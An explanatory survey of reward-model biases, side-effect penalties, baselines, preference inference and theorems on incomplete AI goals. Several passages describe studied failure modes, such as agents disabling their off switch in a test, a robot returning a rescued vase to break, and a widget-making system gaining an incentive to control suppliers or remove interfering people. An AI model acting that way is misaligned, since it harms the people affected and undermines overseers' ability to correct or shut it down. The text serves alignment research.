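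The hard comparisons have the same structure as the choice between jobs A and B, with one answer better in content and the other in style. By marking the correct answer as the winner, RM-Bench adds the importance statement that correctness matters more than style. People sometimes make the same choice. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of answers from a public record of human votes. In each pair, the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting.

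### Training on pairs that differ in one respect

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents CROME, a method that uses matched pairs of answers to train reward models. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first identifies the attributes that determine the quality of an answer to a given question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one of these attributes better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Each original and its rewrite form a pair in which the better answer is known.

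To teach the reward model what to ignore, they also made pairs by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer was useful for that question, so they labelled the pair a tie. The model should then learn not to reward an answer for being longer or better formatted.

The researchers tested the result on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. These are the percentages for one version based on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model:

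| Category | Ordinary training | CROME |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.5 |
| Difficult chat | 63.6 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 87.8 |

The ties contributed to the improvement, since every version that included them did better than one trained without them. The average still rose from 80.6 to 85.2 when a weaker model wrote the pairs, so the gain didn't depend on using Gemini.

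CROME doesn't need a list of irrelevant attributes, but it does need a list of relevant ones, which a language model writes. Its theory assumes that the true quality of an answer depends only on the attributes in that list. Suppose courtesy matters to users but is missing from the list. A tie between a courteous and a rude answer to an unrelated question then pushes the reward model towards giving courtesy no value, although the original human choices may push it the other way. A ceteris paribus statement that didn't mention courtesy would hold it constant and so imply nothing about its value.

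### Changing one thing in a text

Srivastava and colleagues call ideal rewrites, which would change one attribute and only what follows from it, "intractable". Real rewrites also change other things. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o tends to correct spelling whatever else it is asked to change. They therefore rewrote each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of the original and one rewrite, should cancel out the unwanted corrections.

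To test the method, they used an attribute that ought to make no difference: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews received the following scores from a reward model:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

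Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, 0. Across all the reviews, the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero even as the researchers added more errors, while the estimate from one rewrite became increasingly wrong.

The proof that the method works needs two assumptions. The first is that the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions. The second, a form of additivity, is that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the attribute under study. If a reward model penalised spelling mistakes more heavily in formal answers than in casual ones, correcting the spelling in both rewrites would not show how formality affected the score of a misspelt answer.

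When Reber and colleagues applied the method to widely used reward models, they found that length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers had suggested. They concluded that the well-known bias towards long answers might be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. *One Bias After Another* (2026), however, reports significant length biases in every reward model tested. The researchers compared correct answers of different lengths with incorrect ones, and an unbiased model should have chosen the correct answer equally often at every length. An older model favoured long answers, while some newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, preferred short wrong answers to correct ones. The two results are compatible because biases in opposite directions can average out to a small effect, and even a modest bias can change which of two similarly scored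 answers a model prefers.

Some attributes can't change alone even in principle. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests for gender bias with pairs of sentences meant to differ only in a pronoun. In 34 of 240 pairs, replacing "she" with the singular "they" also changes "was" to "were", so the scores partly reflect a difference in grammar. Length is even harder to isolate, because a writer can't lengthen an answer without adding something to it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that penalising length indiscriminately can remove useful content, and that correcting one bias can lead training to favour other features that tend to accompany good answers.

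Anyone who asks for a rewrite also has to decide which changes count as part of the attribute. Reber and colleagues compare the instruction "Rewrite this response to be more helpful" with a longer one that also asks for "additional relevant information or clarification". The longer instruction makes extra information part of helpfulness, but the shorter one leaves open whether it is part of helpfulness or an unwanted change, and the measured value of helpfulness depends on which it is.

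## From preferring an outcome to leaving things unchanged

A language model that corrects the spelling of a text when someone asked it only to change the tone has made a change nobody requested. So has a robot that breaks a vase while fetching coffee. A preference for coffee, all else being equal, does not tell the robot to avoid this. Suppose it has three options:

| Option | Coffee | Vase | Steps |
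|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | no | whole | 0 |
| Long way | yes | whole | 10 |
| Short way | yes | broken | 6 |

The goal is coffee, so the residual consists of the vase and the number of steps. The residual differs in every row, so by Wellman and Doyle's definition the goal doesn't rank any option above another, not even taking the long way above staying put. The robot still has to choose, so it needs a rule from outside the goal. If that rule is to take the shortest plan that gets coffee, the robot will break the vase.

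Adding the goals of keeping the vase whole and taking fewer steps would not help, because each option would still be better than each of the others in some respect. *HarvestBench* (2026) gives language-model agents a similar choice, in which sparing animals not mentioned in the task takes more fuel.

The preservation reading compares each option with a reference state, such as the room at the moment of the request. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* phrases the instruction as "perform task X but avoid side effects to the extent possible". To follow it, a robot needs to know which changes count as side effects and what to measure them against.

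### The frame problem

The frame problem sounds similar, but it is about how to represent what an action leaves unchanged, rather than what an agent should leave unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969. A program that reasons about actions must be able to infer that carrying a cup to the desk doesn't shut the window or change the color of the walls. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, stating each of these separately could take nearly 100,000 statements. The planning language STRIPS avoids this by listing only the facts that each action makes true or false and assuming that all others stay the same.

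With that assumption, a planner can predict all three outcomes in the table. It predicts that the short way breaks the vase and the long way does not, but this prediction gives it no reason to take the long way.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* (Klassen and McIlraith, 2021) compares the frame problem with the problem of avoiding side effects. In both, someone has to fill in what a description leaves unstated, and the usual solution is to minimise change. In the frame problem, this produces a prediction, such as that a vase will stay intact, which is wrong if the vase breaks. But when planners avoid side effects, minimising change is a requirement on the robot, which might correctly predict that its actions will break the vase and still go ahead.

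Language models can still get the predictions wrong. *ProRAC* (2025) reports tests in which a model sometimes predicted changes to objects that an action didn't affect, and sometimes missed changes to objects that it did. A robot that makes such mistakes can't reliably avoid side effects, because it may mispredict which plans have them.

### Rules for planners

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, gave planners two rules that express the preservation reading. One of their examples is a program whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90%, and which does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. Let C be a statement such as "the vase is whole", W₀ the state of the world when the user gives the command, and W₁ to Wₙ the states after each of the plan's n actions. The rules are:

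- dont-disturb(C): if C is true in W₀, it must be true in every state from W₁ to Wₙ.
- restore(C): if C is true in W₀, it must be true in Wₙ, unless the goal requires C to be false.

A dont-disturb rule takes priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over a restore rule. With dont-disturb("the vase is whole"), the robot takes the long way around the vase, and it would not fetch the coffee if there were no way around. With restore("the door is shut"), the robot can open the door and must shut it afterwards if it can, but it fetches the coffee even if it can't.

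The planner checks the dont-disturb rules whenever it considers adding an action. Suppose every document must either exist or have a copy on tape, and the planner is considering deleting a paper that has no copy. It can copy the paper to tape first, or it can drop the deletion and look for another way to free space. If an action does damage only under certain conditions, the planner can also make sure those conditions don't arise.

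Neither rule applies if C is false at the start, so a robot never has to mend a vase that was already broken. This restriction also prevents dont-disturb rules from contradicting one another. A robot cannot obey both "make sure the vase is whole" and "make sure the vase is broken", but a designer can combine dont-disturb("the vase is whole") with dont-disturb("the vase is broken"). Together, these rules require the robot to leave the vase as it found it.

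Restore rules are less reliable in practice. The planner finds a plan for the goal without considering tidiness, then adds actions to clean up. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that this can miss a tidy plan. With restore("the vase is whole"), the planner might choose the short way, find that it can't mend the vase, and abandon the rule, even though the long way would have satisfied it. They expected few such failures in kitchens and computer systems, where most actions are reversible.

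Some goals can't be achieved without using something up. Making an omelette means breaking eggs, and Weld and Etzioni asked how many a robot may break. They considered requiring it to use as few as possible, but a planner might have to examine every plan to obey that rule. They also considered having an agent clean up after other people, but saw that the agent might undo changes those people wanted or start tidying before they had finished.

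Someone has to write all these rules, and a designer who forgot the vase when stating the goal could easily forget it again.

### Counting every change

In 2022 Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, removed the need to list what the robot must preserve. They count every fact that a plan changes as a side effect, unless the goal asks for the change, and look for a plan that achieves the goal with the fewest side effects. To build this count into the planning problem, they require the planner to achieve the goal and then tick off every other fact, with a penalty of 1 for each fact that differs from the start. The plan with the lowest total penalty therefore has the fewest side effects. The robot's own actions add no penalty, so the planner would choose the long way even if it took a thousand steps.

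The number of side effects counted depends on what the planner can represent. If it cannot represent a broken vase, the short way counts as having no side effects. If it can represent the broken vase, the water on the floor and the fallen flowers, breaking the vase counts as three side effects. Klassen and colleagues list this dependence among the method's limitations.

The count also includes only changes that remain at the end of the plan. Klassen and McIlraith describe a shopper who leaves the front door open while buying groceries and locks it on returning. They propose counting the differences from the starting state after every action and summing these counts, which favours plans that keep the door open for less time.

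A small number of changes can do a lot of harm. In one test by Klassen and colleagues, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain, but neither animal can cross oil. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary planner changed 17 facts besides its own goal and put all three of the animals' goals out of reach. Minimising side effects cut this to 13 facts, but all three goals were still out of reach.

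The researchers therefore tried minimising the number of other agents' goals that a plan blocks. The truck's plan then blocked only one goal, although compiling and solving the problem took about 39 seconds, compared with half a second for ordinary planning. In another problem, involving floor tiles, the plan with the fewest side effects changed two facts instead of six, but it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan did not.

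To use this method, someone must list the other agents' possible goals. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot that protects the listed goals may do more damage to unlisted ones.

### Penalties for side effects

Agents that learn from rewards usually avoid side effects by means of a penalty, which allows trade-offs that a strict rule would not. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form as the task reward minus a weighted distance from a baseline state:

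total reward = R − λ × d(current state, baseline)

Here R is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and λ determines how much that distance matters. Suppose coffee is worth 20, each step costs 1, the baseline is the room at the start, and d is the number of facts about the coffee and the vase that have changed by the end:

| Option | Task reward | Changes | Total |
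|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long way | 20 − 10 = 10 | 1 | 10 − λ |
| Short way | 20 − 6 = 14 | 2 | 14 − 2λ |

If λ is below 4, the robot breaks the vase. Between 4 and 10 it takes the long way, and above 10 it stays put, because the coffee itself counts as a change. If d also counts the water on the floor and the fallen flowers, the short way makes four changes, and any λ between about 1.3 and 10 protects the vase. A suitable λ therefore depends on how the designer describes the room.

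Krakovna and colleagues argue that a penalty can let an agent make an omelette while deterring it from breaking a vase. Breaking eggs brings a large reward, which can outweigh the penalty, while walking through a vase saves only a little time. This works as long as λ falls in the right range. In their experiments, they tried eight values of λ for each penalty in each environment and kept the one that performed best by the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not observe. The results therefore show how well each penalty can work when someone chooses λ using those preferences.

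### Choosing a baseline

The baseline determines which changes count as the robot's doing. Researchers have mainly compared three:

| Baseline | State used for comparison | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the robot began | The robot prevents changes by other people |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the robot had never acted | The robot undoes its own good work |
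| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the robot had skipped its latest action | The robot ignores harm that doing nothing would also cause |

Holding everything fixed is sometimes wrong, as Krakovna and colleagues showed with a simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it. The robot's only task is to cross the room, which it can do just as quickly without touching the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three distance measures they tested led the robot to take the sushi off the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the robot could reduce its penalty by preventing the customer from eating it.

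The inaction baseline solves this problem, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the robot had done nothing. But it fails in a second test, where the robot earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an unbroken vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under many of the penalties, the robot saves the vase, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

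Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to do this. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays whole whether or not the robot skips its next action, so the robot receives no further penalty. Delayed harm is harder to detect, because a vase that the robot has just put on the belt is still whole a moment later. To detect the damage, the robot has to simulate doing nothing for several more steps, once from the state after its action and once from the state it would be in if it had skipped the action.

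Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If a robot is driving on a winding road and does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot compared against this baseline would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it works only for driving.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) interprets each baseline as an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. For the starting state baseline, the assumption is that people have already arranged things well. For the inaction baseline, it is that the processes under way will do so if the robot stays out of them. For stepwise inaction, it is that those processes, including people, will keep adjusting to what the robot does.

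### Choosing a distance

An obvious measure of distance is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so once the robot has broken one vase, breaking another hundred adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which measures how many states the robot has made harder to reach:

d(x, b) = (1 / N) × Σₛ max(reach(b, s) − reach(x, s), 0)

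Here x is the current state, b the baseline and N the number of possible states. The sum is over all states s, and reach(x, s) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the robot can get from x to s.

In the simplest version, reach is 1 if the robot can ever get to a state and 0 if it can't. Suppose the robot can move coffee back and forth but can't mend vases. Moving the coffee then has no penalty. Breaking the only vase puts half of all states out of reach, so the penalty is 1/2. If there are many vases, breaking k of them gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first broken vase adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. Breaking a hundred vases has a higher penalty than breaking one, but the last ninety together add less than a thousandth.

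The penalty also depends on how much detail the designer includes when describing the vase. If the description includes whether a whole vase holds flowers, and the robot can put flowers in and take them out, the vase has three possible states instead of two. Breaking it leaves only one of them reachable, so the penalty rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, but somebody would then have to supply the weights or train the robot to learn them.

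Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its real task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect under the i-th function if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward alone. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

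The agent adds up how much an action would change its ability to pursue each of a set of other aims. It divides this sum by the total it could attain across those aims by doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight, λ, and subtracts it from the task reward. An action has a large penalty if it changes how well the agent could pursue many of these aims. Breaking a vase, for example, affects every aim that involves vases.

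The auxiliary functions don't have to include anything the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in their small grid worlds five were enough to produce careful behaviour. Their explanation is that abilities overlap, so preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary aims tends to preserve the ability to pursue the right one. But each random function assigns rewards to states in the agent's description of the world. If a whole vase and a broken one are the same in that description, every function gives them the same reward.

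The researchers changed one design choice at a time to test how much each mattered. The robot had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
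| Full method, stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Starting state as baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Inaction as baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Penalty for losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The off switch shows why the formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the switch makes the agent more able to pursue almost any aim, so a penalty only for losses gives it no reason to leave the switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages improvements people would welcome. The two groups' results differ on one point. In Krakovna and colleagues' version of the test, agents with a starting state baseline did leave the switch alone. Apparently, the details of how researchers implement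 a penalty can matter as much as its general form.

Both measures are based on what the robot itself can still do. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf. The robot can still reach it, so its abilities hardly change, but a shorter person may no longer be able to use it.

### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses these components. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes "no action" as a common baseline for side effects. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers the same three baselines, chooses stepwise inaction, and penalises only negative changes. Penalising only negative changes leaves the robot free to make improvements, but it also ignores gains in the robot's own abilities, and the off-switch test is a reason to be cautious about that.

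*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation to agents that can't observe everything. This low-impact objective is one of five, ranked below deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, but above the task. Low impact, like a don't-disturb rule, therefore takes priority over getting the coffee.

In the single-round version of Nayebi's model, "do nothing" means that the world stays as it is, so the baseline is what the agent currently believes about the world. A change that was about to happen anyway would count towards the penalty, as it does with a starting state baseline. The proofs don't require any particular set of auxiliary utilities, so a designer who wants the penalty to cover the vase must make sure that at least one of them depends on it.

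In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) penalize an action by λ times how much it changes a set of evaluators' scores relative to a baseline action. They adjust λ according to how often bad outcomes occur, so the designer no longer has to guess it, but someone must decide which outcomes are bad.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that research on unrequested changes by language-model agents has mostly tested finished systems. The paper instead explores training agents not to make such changes.

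### Inferring what to preserve

A penalty for every change applies equally to a broken vase and a welcome improvement, unless the designer has already distinguished them. Shah and colleagues tried to infer the difference from the state of the room. Their method turns Russell's premise, that the world already roughly reflects what people want, into a calculation. For example, if Alice has been using a room for some time and its fragile vase is still whole, she was probably taking care not to break it.

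The robot considers many possible sets of preferences for Alice. For each one, it simulates how she would have behaved and calculates how likely the room would be to end up in its present state. It then chooses the preferences that make this state most likely and combines them with the task it was given.

Suppose Alice would break the vase on half of her trips across the room if she didn't care about it, and never if she did. After one trip, an unbroken vase is twice as probable if she cares as if she doesn't. After five trips, it is 2⁵ = 32 times as probable. The carpet provides much less information, because it would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

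Shah and colleagues compared this method with a robot that followed only its stated task, one that also paid a penalty for any departure from the starting state, and one that used relative reachability:

| Test | Stated task only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Moving toy train | fail | fail | pass | pass |
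| Train needs a battery, task mentions the train | pass | partly | partly | pass |
| Train needs a battery, task omits the train | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fail | pass | pass | fail |

In the second test, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any change breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. The method that infers preferences avoids this. Alice never broke the train, which suggests that she cares about it, but its exact position is no evidence of what she wants.

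In the battery tests, the train stops after ten time steps unless someone gives it a new battery. There were two spare batteries when Alice began and one when the robot arrived. Alice would want the robot to use the last one, even when its task is only to go to a door. Both penalties count taking the battery as a side effect. When the task mentions the train, robots with either penalty succeed only if the penalty is small. When it doesn't, they let the train stop. The robot that infers preferences concludes from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wants to keep the train running.

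It also concludes that Alice doesn't want batteries, because a dislike of batteries would explain the missing one almost as well. That mistake does no harm in this test, but a robot that acted on it elsewhere might use up batteries for no reason. In another test, with apple trees and a basket, the robot has no stated task. It sees apples in the basket, infers that Alice wants them there, and picks more. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

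The method fails when the vase is far from Alice's route. She would have left it whole whether or not she cared about it, so its condition provides almost no evidence of her preferences. The robot's own route passes through the vase, so the robot breaks it. The robot avoids the vase if it doesn't know where Alice started, because it then considers routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase and infers that she probably cared about it. Knowing less about Alice's past makes the robot more careful here, although the vase is no better evidence of what she actually wanted.

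The robot also needs a reasonable estimate of how long Alice has been in the room. If the estimate is too short, the robot learns little, because a few actions could have served many purposes. If it is too long, the robot still tends to learn what to avoid, but it underestimates how much Alice cares about her tasks, because someone who has picked only two apples in a hundred time steps doesn't seem to want apples very much.

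In the experiments, the robot had a hand-written list of features, including the number of broken vases, and a complete model of how the room worked. Shah and colleagues hoped to relax both requirements, but they also described a preference that the method would miss in principle. People need oxygen in the air, but they did nothing to put it there. A robot that looked only for the results of human effort would not infer that it should leave the oxygen there.

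## What optimisation does to attributes the goal leaves out

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) also uses oxygen as an example. People give a machine the goal of reversing ocean acidification. It develops a catalyst that restores the water's pH, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

A preference for less acidic oceans, all else being equal, doesn't rank healthy oceans with thin air against acidic oceans with normal air. The machine chose the first, so something besides the stated preference must have ranked them.

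### How silence becomes indifference

Many systems rank outcomes by a numerical score. If a designer bases that score only on the acidity of the oceans, two outcomes with equally acidic oceans get the same score, however much their oxygen levels differ. The stated preference left these outcomes incomparable, but the score makes them equally good.

Let x be the values of the attributes that a goal mentions, and r the values of all the others. "All else being equal" compares (x, r) with (x′, r′) only if r and r′ are the same. A score S that depends only on x ranks (x, r) above (x′, r′) whenever S(x) > S(x′), whatever r and r′ are. This has the same effect as the strong interpretation that Doyle and Wellman rejected. For example, if S measures only the health of the oceans, an agent that maximises S will accept any loss of oxygen in return for any improvement in the oceans, however small.

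Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, made the general argument that if the objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimising system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that people may care about one of those variables.

*Human Compatible* applies this to a self-driving car. A passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible, and the car drives at 180 miles per hour. If the passenger then tells it to obey the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic. Each correction protects one attribute and leaves the car free to sacrifice others for speed. Russell thinks engineers can eventually add enough corrections for driving, because the effects are local and they can test the car, but they would have no such chance to practise with a system that affects the whole world.

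### What an order for coffee conveys

*Human Compatible* also considers the "all else being equal" reading of orders, which it credits in a note to Wellman and Doyle. In Russell's example, Harriet stops at a petrol station in the desert and sends her robot, Robbie, to fetch coffee. The station has none. Robbie treats the order as a goal to achieve regardless of the consequences, so he travels two hundred miles to the nearest town and returns ten days later with a cup of dried-up coffee.

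On the other reading, Harriet has told Robbie only that she prefers coffee to no coffee, all else being equal. Russell acknowledges that coffee usually costs money and that this preference doesn't show whether Harriet would pay for it.

Russell fills part of this gap with an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how people convey more than their words literally mean. Harriet's request for coffee implies that she thought it was available nearby at a reasonable price. If the nearest cup is two hundred miles away or costs $22, Robbie should probably report back. This helps more with attributes that people normally consider when they order coffee, such as price and distance, than with the oxygen in the air, which hardly anyone considers.

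### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete goal is certain to do harm. Their model has five parts:

- **Attributes:** A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- **True utility:** The person's utility, U, rises whenever any attribute rises.
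- **Shared resource:** Every attribute uses up some of a limited resource. Once the resource runs out, one attribute can rise only if another falls.
- **Proxy:** The robot receives a score that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them.
- **Optimisation:** The robot changes the world gradually, bringing the proxy as close as possible to its highest attainable value.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute included in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

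For example, suppose nine units of a resource are split over three attributes. True utility is the sum of the three square roots, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before. The proxy is the sum of the first two square roots. If the robot starts at (1, 1, 7) and raises the first two attributes equally, it passes through these states:

| State | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
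| (1, 1, 7) | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| (4, 4, 1) | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 0) | 4.24 | 4.24 |

At first the robot helps, because the first two attributes are scarce and the third is plentiful. True utility peaks at (3, 3, 3), but the proxy keeps rising, so someone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout. Between the last two rows, the robot gives up a unit that the person values at 1.00 for a gain of 0.24.

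### How bad the result can be

The loss in this example is limited because the third attribute cannot fall below zero. Whether the person ends up worse off also depends on the starting point. Starting from (0, 0, 9), the robot would raise true utility from 3.00 to 4.24, even though it would use up all of the third attribute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the loss of utility has no limit. For every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a state too far away in any direction is either impossible or has utility below u. If some unmentioned attribute can also fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower, whatever the value of u.

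The proof extends the argument for the first theorem:

1. Among the possible states with utility of at least u, find the one with the highest proxy. Compactness guarantees that there is one.
2. Lower an unmentioned attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise a mentioned one. This is possible if the unmentioned attribute has not reached its minimum.
3. The new state has a higher proxy than any state with utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u.
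4. As the robot pushes the proxy towards its maximum, it must eventually pass the state found in step 1. Every state with a higher proxy than that one has utility below u.

The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

To see the effect of the minimum, let the third attribute go below zero, as a bank balance can, and let an attribute with value x contribute −e^(−x) to utility. The proxy again counts only the first two attributes, and the values still add up to nine. True utility is −0.74 at (1, 1, 7) and at best −0.15, at (3, 3, 3). The final state depends on how far the third attribute can fall:

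| Minimum of third attribute | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4.5, 4.5, 0) | −1.02 |
| −1 | (5, 5, −1) | −2.73 |
| −5 | (7, 7, −5) | −148 |
| −10 | (9.5, 9.5, −10) | −22,026 |

Between the first row and the last, the proxy rises by only 0.02.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but can include only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, true utility eventually falls below its starting level.

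The loss is limited here too, so the example shows that an incomplete goal can do harm, but not that the harm can be unlimited. The resource constraint caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100, so pushing an attribute below zero would use up the resource instead of freeing it. If the proxy is the sum of two attributes, optimising it sets those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero. True utility, the sum of all four, is then 14.1, compared with a maximum of 20.

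### When the argument fails

The theorems require every attribute to compete for the same resource. If the first two attributes shared six units and the third had three of its own, the robot could reach (3, 3, 3) and would gain nothing by lowering the third attribute. But it would also have no reason to protect that attribute, because (3, 3, 0) would get the same score. The model also excludes cases where improving one attribute improves another, as when cleaning a river for fish also helps swimmers. The argument still applies to many attributes, because most projects use time, money, energy or space that people could use for something else.

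The theorems also assume that the robot optimises as far as it can. In the square-root example, true utility falls below its starting level only when about 0.2 of the third attribute's original seven units remain. A robot that stopped well before then would leave the person better off. But the robot can't tell from the proxy when to stop, so the limit has to come from something else.

A designer could instead give the robot a modest target. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI system that makes widgets. If its goal is to make as many as possible, taking control of the world's resources would help. If its goal is to make exactly 15, ordinary methods seem sufficient. But suppose the system loses (v − 15)² points for making v widgets, and random events affect production. Its expected score is then:

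−variance of v − (average of v − 15)²

Ordinary methods can bring the average to 15, which makes the second term zero. To improve the first term, the system has to make production more predictable, perhaps by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers or removing people who might interfere.

A modest target therefore doesn't remove the incentive for control, but may make it much weaker. If the variance is 4, perfect control can gain the system at most 4 points, so a penalty of more than 4 points for taking control would outweigh the gain. With no limit on the number of widgets, the gain from control could exceed any fixed penalty.

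### Holding the rest fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, as the preservation reading requires. The proxy is the person's true utility with those attributes fixed at their starting values. In every state this robot can reach, the proxy equals true utility, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

At (1, 1, 7), this robot can do nothing useful, because seven of the nine units are in the third attribute and the other two units are already split equally between the first two attributes. So it misses the improvement to (3, 3, 3). From (2, 0, 7), it could move one unit from the first attribute to the second, which would raise true utility from 4.06 to 4.65.

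To build such a robot, someone has to turn "keep everything else fixed" into instructions for attributes nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult. The side-effect penalties described earlier are attempts to do it approximately.

### Revising the goal as work proceeds

Another solution is to replace the proxy as the world changes. In a second version of the model, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off.

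This is not enough if the robot may be wasteful. Before the first check, it could destroy a large amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. In the worst case, the person's best choice is to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only when that helps to raise the proxy.

The person should then choose the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this quantity sensitivity:

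sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The numerator is how fast utility rises with attribute i, and the denominator is how fast resource use rises with it. In the example with square roots, the three sensitivities are:

| State | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| (4, 4, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

At the start, the proxy should contain the first two attributes, because a unit of either is worth more than a unit of the third. At (3, 3, 3), a unit of each attribute is worth the same, so the person should stop the robot. If the robot has already reached (4, 4, 1), the person should put the third attribute into the proxy.

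Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, an efficient robot that raises the proxy also raises true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its current state. The person must therefore check before the robot has changed the world too much, and a faster robot needs more frequent checks. This is why Russell's method of correcting the car one fault at a time would be dangerous for a machine that could change the atmosphere before anyone noticed.

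Revising the proxy each round while the robot keeps the omitted attributes fixed can lead to the best possible state. Each round's proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes. From (1, 2, 6), the first round balances the first and third attributes to give (3.5, 2, 3.5). The next could balance the first and second to give (2.75, 2.75, 3.5). Further rounds bring the state ever closer to (3, 3, 3). The proof assumes that each extra unit of an attribute adds no more value than the last and takes at least as many resources.

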